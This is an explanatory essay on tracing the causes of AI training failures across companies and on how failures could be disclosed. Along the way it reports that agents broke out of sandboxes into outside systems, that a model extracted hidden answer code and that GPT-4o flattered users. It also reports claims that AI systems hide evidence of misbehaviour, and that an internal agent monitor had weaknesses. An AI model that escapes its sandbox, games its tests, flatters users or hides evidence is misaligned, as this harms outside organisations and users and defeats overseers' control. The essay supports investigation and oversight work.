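Wijk and colleagues, the outside investigators, didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out, and their job did not include confirming its claims. The public therefore has an independent account of what the agents did in July, but only OpenAI's account of how training prepared them to do it. The investigators also had no mandate to ask whether the research model that did most of the work had generated training data for released models, which is how a fault in an unreleased model could spread to customers. Europe's reporting rules may not cover that research model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented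 the Hugging Face breach*.

In June, METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. This looks more significant beside OpenAI's report, because the agent that OpenAI had rewarded for copying the hidden library behaved similarly. But OpenAI doesn't say that this agent was part of Sol's training. Investigators would have to search Sol's records to find out.

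Anthropic has had a similar failure. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported in October that Claude models had reached the internet from supposedly sealed test environments and entered outside organisations' systems. METR was investigating those incidents too. When it finishes, it will have examined much the same failure at two developers, the closest anyone has come to the case of A and B. But METR would need training records from both developers to determine whether the failures shared a cause, and its investigation of OpenAI did not include them.

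### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Both companies have since started embedding evaluators, on quite different terms.

Anthropic first named the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

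The arrangement with METR goes further. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on October 15 that six METR employees had offices, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may publicly dispute those redactions without revealing what they cover.

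Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic wants such access to extend to training and safeguards. That should allow METR to examine reward signals and environments, although Anthropic treats details of its training as trade secrets and may redact them. METR could then identify the exact grader that caused a failure but be unable to describe it in enough detail to help B.

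OpenAI announced four partners a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table shows what each partner examines and which training material it may see.

| Partner | What it examines | Training material |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether training encouraged this | Selected checkpoints, relevant training data, records of interventions in training |
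| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far | Checkpoints, training outputs and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's post-training alignment tests | Selected models, test results and data on model behaviour |
| Goodfire | The internals of models, to monitor and debug training runs | Access to internal models and training runs |

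Apollo Research's pilot is the most relevant to attribution. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI studying four subjects, including "whether training incentivizes subversion." Records of interventions could show when OpenAI changed a reward and what it hoped to fix. With those records and the checkpoints from before and after the change, Apollo might be able to test whether it had the intended effect. But Apollo's question covers only attempts to undermine oversight, so flattery or cheating on software tests would count only if it were part of such an attempt.

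METR's work at OpenAI may be better suited to investigating reward hacking, because METR can sample training outputs and saved copies of the model from the same run. It can also set its own priorities within that run. But the description of its access doesn't mention reward scores or grader code. Without those, METR could show that a habit grew during training but not what rewarded it.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review how well OpenAI's evaluations capture behaviours such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking. The project will not review OpenAI's training, but it might find that OpenAI still has no good test for a fault like the one in GPT-4o. Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire also plans to publish some of them.

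Apollo's and Transluce's projects were announced only in mid-November, so it is too early to judge them by their findings. METR has reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings and one on automated research. A METR employee also spent three weeks at OpenAI with a Redwood colleague and found several new weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The exercise tested how well OpenAI would catch misbehaviour, not where the misbehaviour came from.

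METR now has people looking at unreleased material from both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it may not be able to compare the two. Clubic reports that METR colleagues, even those on other Anthropic projects, can't see the work of the six people at Anthropic. Presumably the team at OpenAI can't either. Anthropic restricts access to its model architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other companies, although that work is what would help them find a shared cause of failures.

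If investigators at Anthropic find a faulty grader, their colleagues at OpenAI may learn of it only from the published report. A short public description of what the grader rewarded might be enough for them to start looking for the same fault at OpenAI.

### Whether the terms are too restrictive

Many safety researchers think OpenAI has fallen well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes and no access to Slack, where employees discuss their work. She said only two of the four seemed to be really allowed to talk to staff. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's assignment is "less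 expansive" than METR had proposed. METR had asked for access to the code and infrastructure, including training code, comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

METR defends working under such limits in its earlier reports. It argues that developers can share specific technical details more readily if those details stay confidential, and that they may reasonably check a report for trade secrets. It also worries that a company that suffers for inviting investigators in will not do so again. The Hugging Face investigation gives this view some support. OpenAI initially offered two days and about 285 transcripts, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the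 investigators pointed out the limits of this data, OpenAI invited them back twice and added 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, selected with a much simpler search. The additional access considerably improved their conclusions.

METR admits that this dependence on goodwill affected its judgement calls on drafting and redaction, because Wijk and colleagues were conscious that they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the balance of power between evaluators and companies as lopsided, and Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both at first sought significant control over what outsiders could publish.

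There is little reason to doubt the conclusions METR published. It took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, apart from roughly $400,000 of computing credits that it used there, and it was unusually candid about its limits. But its defence mostly addresses whether confidentiality distorted its answers, and the agreed questions mattered more for tracing a cause. The Hugging Face report states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the investigators' conclusions. They drew no conclusions about how training produced the behaviour, so that statement gives no assurance about training.

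The critics may undervalue OpenAI's new pilots. An investigator would learn more about a faulty reward from narrow access to training data and intervention records than from broad access to finished models. The restrictions on talking to staff are more damaging than the narrow access, because written records don't always explain why someone changed a reward. An engineer may be the only person who remembers that a small penalty, added to make answers drier, was also limiting flattery.

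Employees may hesitate to volunteer such information. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for, in its words, violating its policies on sensitive company information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

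If an engineer did tell Apollo about the penalty, Apollo could publish it only after confirming it independently or getting a formal attestation from OpenAI. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions. B would then know that something was missing from the explanation, but not that it should check its own reward for a similar penalty.

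## What disclosure would make attribution possible

Developer B could search its reward for a forgotten penalty if it knew that a similar one had mattered at developer A. A useful disclosure gives other companies something they can look up or test, which requires much less than the whole training recipe. To support the four claims that establish a shared cause, A has to disclose a comparison with a model trained without the ingredient, a precise description of the ingredient, its amount in a unit B can also measure, and whatever had limited the fault.

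If B's own model has visibly failed, B can retrain it without the ingredient. If the failure disappears, B's dose was evidently large enough to cause it and nothing offset its effect, so B doesn't need A's figures to establish this. B still needs A's description of the ingredient and a good way to measure the failure. The other figures help B decide whether such an expensive experiment is worthwhile, especially if its model seems fine.

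### A format for failure reports

No organisation has adopted the format below. It is this reference's own synthesis, based on the four claims and the gaps in the disclosures described so far.

| Field | What developer A states | What it helps to establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ingredient | What it was, in terms another company can look up, and where it entered training | Whether B has it |
| Models affected | Every version trained with it, and any model trained on their outputs | Who may have inherited the fault |
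| Dose | The share of training affected and how far the ingredient moved the reward | Whether B has enough of it |
| Offsetting signals | Whatever held the fault in check, and any change to it | Whether B has similar protection |
| Comparison | The ablation, or the nearest substitute, and the model it used | Whether the ingredient caused A's failure |
| Test for others | A procedure other developers can run on their own pipelines | Whether B has the ingredient or the fault |
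| Withheld | What A knows but won't publish, listed separately from what A doesn't know | How far to rely on the rest |

Since the weight of a signal is a poor measure of dose, the format needs another unit. For graders that had accidentally seen the chain of thought, Redwood Research suggested dividing the resulting change in reward by the usual spread of rewards. The same idea can be adapted to other signals:

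dose per answer = weight × (average score of faulty answers − average score of sound answers) / usual spread of total reward

In the shop example with equal weights, A's approval score was 0.9 for the flattering answer and 0.4 for the frank one. If total rewards typically vary by 0.25, A's dose is 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 1. B's approval score had the same weight but was 0.7 for the flattering answer and 0.6 for the frank one, so B's dose is 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.2. A can publish its dose without revealing the weight or the scores, but it also has to state how much of the training the figure covers.

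### The GPT-4o update in this format

OpenAI's two posts on the sycophantic update of April 2025 would fill in the form as follows.

| Field | What OpenAI published | Still blank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ingredient | An additional reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks; changes involving memory and fresher data, "among others" | How a click became a score; what the other changes were; where each change entered training |
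| Models affected | The version released in April 2025 | Which other versions had any of these ingredients |
| Dose | Nothing | Everything |
| Offsetting signals | A "primary reward signal" had limited sycophancy and lost influence | What it measured; how much influence it lost |
| Comparison | Each change "had looked beneficial individually" | Any measurement of sycophancy with and without a change |
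| Test for others | Nothing | Everything |
| Withheld | Nothing | Which of these blanks OpenAI could fill |

A rival can immediately tell whether it rewards its own model for users' clicks. If it does, the missing sycophancy test is probably the most serious gap in the disclosure. The rival could retrain without the clicks, but it would have to choose its own test, and different tests can point to different training stages. It wouldn't know whether its test would have caught OpenAI's update.

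Having used such clicks for years shouldn't reassure the rival either, because OpenAI did not make clear in its posts how new its own use of them was.

Other gaps in the disclosure matter more to a regulator that can demand documents. The regulator can't write a precise request about changes that OpenAI called "others". It also can't tell whether there is a comparison to ask for, because OpenAI didn't separate what it withheld from what it didn't know. It needs the list of affected versions to work out which users the failure reached.

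Academics can't make OpenAI disclose how much weight it gave its click-based reward, and not knowing that weight is their main obstacle. A researcher could add a similar reward to an open model and look for the weight at which the model starts to flatter people, but couldn't tell whether OpenAI's weight was above or below that point. The researcher would also have to guess what the reward was weighed against, since OpenAI didn't describe its primary signal.

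OpenAI admitted that its release notes hadn't included enough detail about the changes, and promised to list known limitations with future updates. A list of limitations wouldn't have helped in April, because OpenAI didn't yet know about the problem. A list of training changes would have given other developers something to check as soon as users complained.

An adequate report could be quite short. Suppose OpenAI had written that a model trained to predict thumbs-up clicks scored every answer in the last third of RL, with a weight of 0.3 (all figures here are invented). Suppose it had also reported that, on a named public test, 5% of answers were sycophantic before the update, 14% with it, and 6% after retraining without the click signal. OpenAI could have said in the same report that it was withholding the content of its primary signal. Readers would still have learned that removing the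 click signal undid eight of the nine percentage points the update added, and any company could have looked for a similar signal and run the same test.

### What a developer should report and what it should keep

Public databases of AI incidents contain almost no information about post-training. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that these databases rely on news articles and voluntary submissions. One database attributed a chatbot's offensive remarks to "distributional bias". With fuller records, investigators might have learned whether the instructions to human raters caused them.

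Ezell and colleagues propose that an incident report give the exact model and system version, non-sensitive settings, and logs with private details removed. For investigators, the developer would keep the complete logs, training documentation, and a change log for each new version, covering the data, feedback and learning methods used in the update.

A change log would probably identify what OpenAI left unnamed when it wrote "among others". It might not show how strongly OpenAI applied each change, because a developer could list its data and methods without recording the reward weights or the score each grader gave. Developers should keep those scores, since nobody can reconstruct them from a description of the method.

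Developers also need to keep records long enough to investigate failures. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping full activity logs for an initial period and extending it if an investigation begins, and they cite Anthropic's 30-day default for users' inputs and outputs as an existing practice. Thirty days may be right for private conversations but is far too short for training records. OpenAI, for example, published its explanation of the goblins about five months after GPT-5.1 launched. Developers may also have to protect the records from their own models. An October 2026 post listed in METR's *Updates* argues that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and that companies should treat the tools for observing these systems as critical to security.

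### When a fault is worth reporting

A developer may find a dangerous ingredient before anything goes wrong. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, distinguish hazards, which are conditions inside a system, from near misses and events that cause harm. A loophole in B's grader is therefore a hazard even if B's model has never exploited it. A reporting system limited to near misses and harmful events would not cover this loophole, even though A's report should prompt B to look for it.

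Legal definitions of AI incidents are mostly based on harm. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act's definition of a serious incident was written for AI systems and never adapted to models. Of its four kinds of harm, only serious harm to property or the environment could plausibly cover the Hugging Face break-in. In the United States, three of the four triggers in the proposed FRONTIER Act require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. One of the three is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, but an unexploited loophole still wouldn't count.

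The bill would also create a public registry of the larger frontier developers. An agency that learns of a fault in one company's training could use the registry to see which others to ask.

Others besides developers also have relevant information. Wei and Heim describe an estimate that the US aviation regulator's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most of the reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. In AI, a supplier of RL environments may be the first to discover a loophole in an environment it has sold to several developers. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* proposes combining compulsory reports from organisations with voluntary reports and reports from the public. A supplier could use the voluntary channel.

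### METR's proposal for investigating causes

Someone else may need to check the explanation A gives in a report. On July 28, 2026, METR proposed how independent researchers could investigate serious misbehaviour by AI agents. The Decoder describes two groups of questions. The first concerns the behaviour itself, including the conditions in which it occurred, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it deceived anyone, and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. The second concerns the cause, including whether particular RL runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fix would deal with the underlying cause.

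The question about the fix is especially useful to B, because if A's patch only hides the behaviour, copying it would give B false confidence.

METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. It also wants them to have complete transcripts or the environments, to be able to interview staff, and to use AI classifiers to search the training data for similar behaviour. The most thorough investigations would include ablations. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner.

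The search of the training data bears most directly on the dose, because it would show how often the model had practised the behaviour. But developers would need to disclose the rewards along with the count. If agents left their permitted environment in one training attempt in a thousand, training could have strengthened or weakened the habit, depending on how the graders scored those attempts.

Rare behaviour is also hard to count. Suppose one million training attempts include 1,000 escapes, and a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the other attempts. It will flag 900 real escapes and 9,990 harmless attempts, so only about 8% of the attempts it flags are real escapes. People would have to read a sample and correct the count. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the AI analysis of the Hugging Face transcripts "very credulous" because the agents' own reasoning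 often swayed it, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

An investigation like this could establish the cause of A's failure better than anything published so far, but the investigators would need similar access at B to show that both failures had the same cause.

### Lessons from aviation

All of this depends on the company's consent. In September 2026, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI called for a US federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. As quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they point out that the board can issue subpoenas, speak with employees and hire outside experts, and that aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records.

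They would also give developers some protection. Investigations would open only on clear triggers and cover only the incident in question, a statute would protect certain confidential information, and one agency would take priority so that companies didn't face several inquiries at once. The limit to a single incident would need careful wording, because a strict version could stop investigators from asking whether another company had used the same grader, just as OpenAI's terms excluded the question of a broader pattern.

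The duty to preserve evidence would also have to give investigators access to it. Readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* noted that OpenAI encrypted the main model in the Hugging Face incident when deactivating it. OpenAI may have had good security reasons, and encrypting a model does not destroy it, but investigators would need a secure way to run it.

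Aviation also partly separates learning from punishment. In the United States, people suing for damages can't use the board's own accident reports as evidence, though they can use its investigators' factual reports. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely serve both purposes well, because people who fear a fine won't volunteer their mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration, the regulator, runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of aviation workers. A similar programme for AI could let engineers report a faulty grader without risking penalties, while a separate authority dealt with companies that had harmed people.

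The comparison with aviation is weaker when it comes to finding other companies with the same problem. When investigators trace a plane crash to a part, the regulator can order every operator of the affected aircraft types to inspect it, because it has approved the design of each type. Nobody keeps a comparable record of which graders, reward signals and RL environments were used in different companies' models. An AI safety board with full legal powers could find the cause of a failure at one company and still not know which others shared it. A cheap first step would be to give commercially sold environments version numbers and have suppliers keep records of their buyers.

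### Four routes for the information

Not everyone has to see the same records. The table compares four ways to pass on what A knows.

| Route | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public release by A | That the ingredient caused A's failure, if A includes a good comparison | Whether B has the ingredient at a harmful dose, until B checks and publishes the answer |
| Exchange between rivals | Whether B has the ingredient, and how the two doses compare | Whether A's causal claim is right, if A has no ablation; outsiders can't verify anything |
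| Confidential inspection | All four claims, if inspectors see both companies' records and can order retraining | What other developers should check, if redactions hide the ingredient |
| Yes-or-no queries under audit | Whether B has the ingredient, and whether its dose exceeds a stated level | What caused A's failure; any offsetting signal that nobody asked about |

In a system of audited queries, a regulator or industry body would send every developer the same question, such as "Did any grader used in training a released model receive that model's chain of thought?" Each developer would answer "yes", "no" or "not recorded", and an auditor would check the answer against the developer's records. Companies would reveal little else and would avoid much of the direct contact between rivals that worries competition lawyers.

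Questions to companies have to be about things their engineers can look up. Companies would interpret "Did your primary reward signal become too weak?" in different ways, so their answers would be unreliable.

A confirmed "no" rules out this cause, so it is more useful than a confirmed "yes", which only shows that B should investigate further.

Even yes-or-no answers can reveal secrets if someone asks enough questions. If B's weight on user approval lies between 0 and 1, a rival that could ask whether it is above 0.5, then above 0.25 or 0.75, and so on, would know it to within 1/128 after seven questions. The body running the system would therefore have to limit questions about dose. It would also have to be careful about announcing totals, because if two developers answer and the total is one "yes", each knows what the other said.

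The routes work best together. Developer A could publish the ingredient and a test, every other developer could answer a query about it, and inspectors could focus on companies that answer "yes" and whose models show the failure. Exchange between rivals is most useful in the first days, when A has a suspicion it isn't ready to publish.

### Reasons for secrecy, and replies

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything, but the reasons apply to some fields much more than to others.

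#### Competitive advantage and copying

Companies spend heavily to find rewards and tasks that improve a model. Describing a fault reveals little about these, since A will usually have removed the faulty ingredient. Expressing the dose as a ratio also avoids revealing the size of the RL run, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive. The commercial objection to disclosure is strongest for the offsetting signals field, because it describes the part of the recipe that works. A could reasonably show that field only to inspectors bound by confidentiality.

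Developers may not volunteer even a disclosure that gives away little, because the one that discloses loses some advantage and the others benefit. Suppose ten developers each have one failure a year. A developer that reports its failure loses 5 units of advantage and saves each of the other nine 1 unit. If all ten report, each comes out ahead by 9 − 5 = 4. But a developer that stays silent while the others report gains 9. This is a reason to make the basic fields compulsory, so that no developer is put at a disadvantage by being the only one to report.

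Another worry is that rivals could copy an environment or training method from the report. A can often avoid this by demonstrating the fault on an open model. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, from the UK AI Security Institute, partly reproduced Anthropic's reward-hacking result outside Anthropic's production systems. The institute released its code and some model checkpoints, so others can study the effect without Anthropic's environments. A small demonstration may miss part of the original fault, so A should say how closely the two match.

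#### Help to attackers

A report could also help people who want to manipulate a model. If A announced that users' clicks strongly influenced its training, a group might coordinate its clicks. In computer security, the usual practice is to fix a flaw before publishing it. Many training faults would be little use to an attacker, because exploiting them requires influence over the training.

Developers may fix a flaw before disclosing it, but they should then explain what caused it. Ezell and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it. The public notices describe the attack but omit the details that would show how and why the model complied, so other developers can't tell whether their own models have the same weakness.

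#### Legal liability

If a company writes that its reward harmed users, that statement could become evidence against the company. Its lawyers will prefer "may have played a part" to "caused". Careful scientists may choose the same words, so readers can't tell whether the wording reflects legal or scientific caution.

A rule like the one in aviation could keep the investigators' analysis out of damages suits while leaving the underlying logs available to courts. Protecting the logs as well would go too far, because a company could then attach its records to a report to keep them from people it had harmed. Companies would also need to be required to keep records, since fear of lawsuits is a reason to delete them.

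#### False reassurance

An incomplete report may do harm by falsely reassuring other developers. If one developer names an ingredient that caused a failure, another might search for that ingredient, find nothing and stop looking, even though its model has the same fault for a different reason. A regulator might also treat a completed disclosure form as proof that someone has explained the failure.

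A can reduce this risk by listing what it withheld and what it doesn't know, provided readers take the list seriously. Redwood Research considered assuming the best about missing evidence, assuming the worst, and disregarding claims for which a company shares no evidence. Disregarding such claims is a sensible default for a failure report. Assuming the worst makes sense when B's safety case depends on the missing fact, because B then bears the risk if A disclosed selectively.

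B should run the behavioural test even when its records are clean. If the test finds the fault, B knows to look for a different cause.

### When complete records are not enough

A company could keep every record, open them all to investigators, and still not know which part of its training caused a failure. OpenAI believed that several changes had acted together in the GPT-4o update. In an earlier example, two changes caused flattery only in combination, so removing either one fixed it. The cause is harder to detect when either change is enough by itself, because removing only one doesn't stop the flattery.

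Suppose the shop model starts with weights of 0.8 on correctness and 0.2 on approval, and two changes each add 0.5 to approval. With both changes, correctness makes up 0.8/2.0, or 40%, of the total weight. If the developer removes either change, correctness's share rises to 0.8/1.5, or 53%, which is still below the 5/9 threshold, so the flattering answer still scores higher. A developer that tested the changes by removing one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although each was enough to cause the failure.

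Testing every combination of ten post-training changes would show which ones, alone or together, are responsible for a failure, but it would take 1,024 runs. At a hypothetical $100,000 per run, that would cost about $102 million, not counting repeat runs to separate real effects from random variation. A standard statistical design could test the ten changes in 32 runs, for $3.2 million. That design relies on the assumption that no three changes act together, and its results can't always show which pair of changes is responsible.

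Developers can run such tests on a smaller model, but an interaction that appears at one size may be absent at another. They can also rescore saved answers under different weights. This takes little compute and shows which answers the training would have favoured, but not how the model would have changed over thousands of training steps.

When A can't tell which ingredient caused a failure, it can still report the condition under which the model failed. In the shop example, the model fails when correctness makes up less than 5/9 of the total weight. B could check that share in its own reward even if it had used neither of A's changes, though its threshold would depend on how its signals score the answers.
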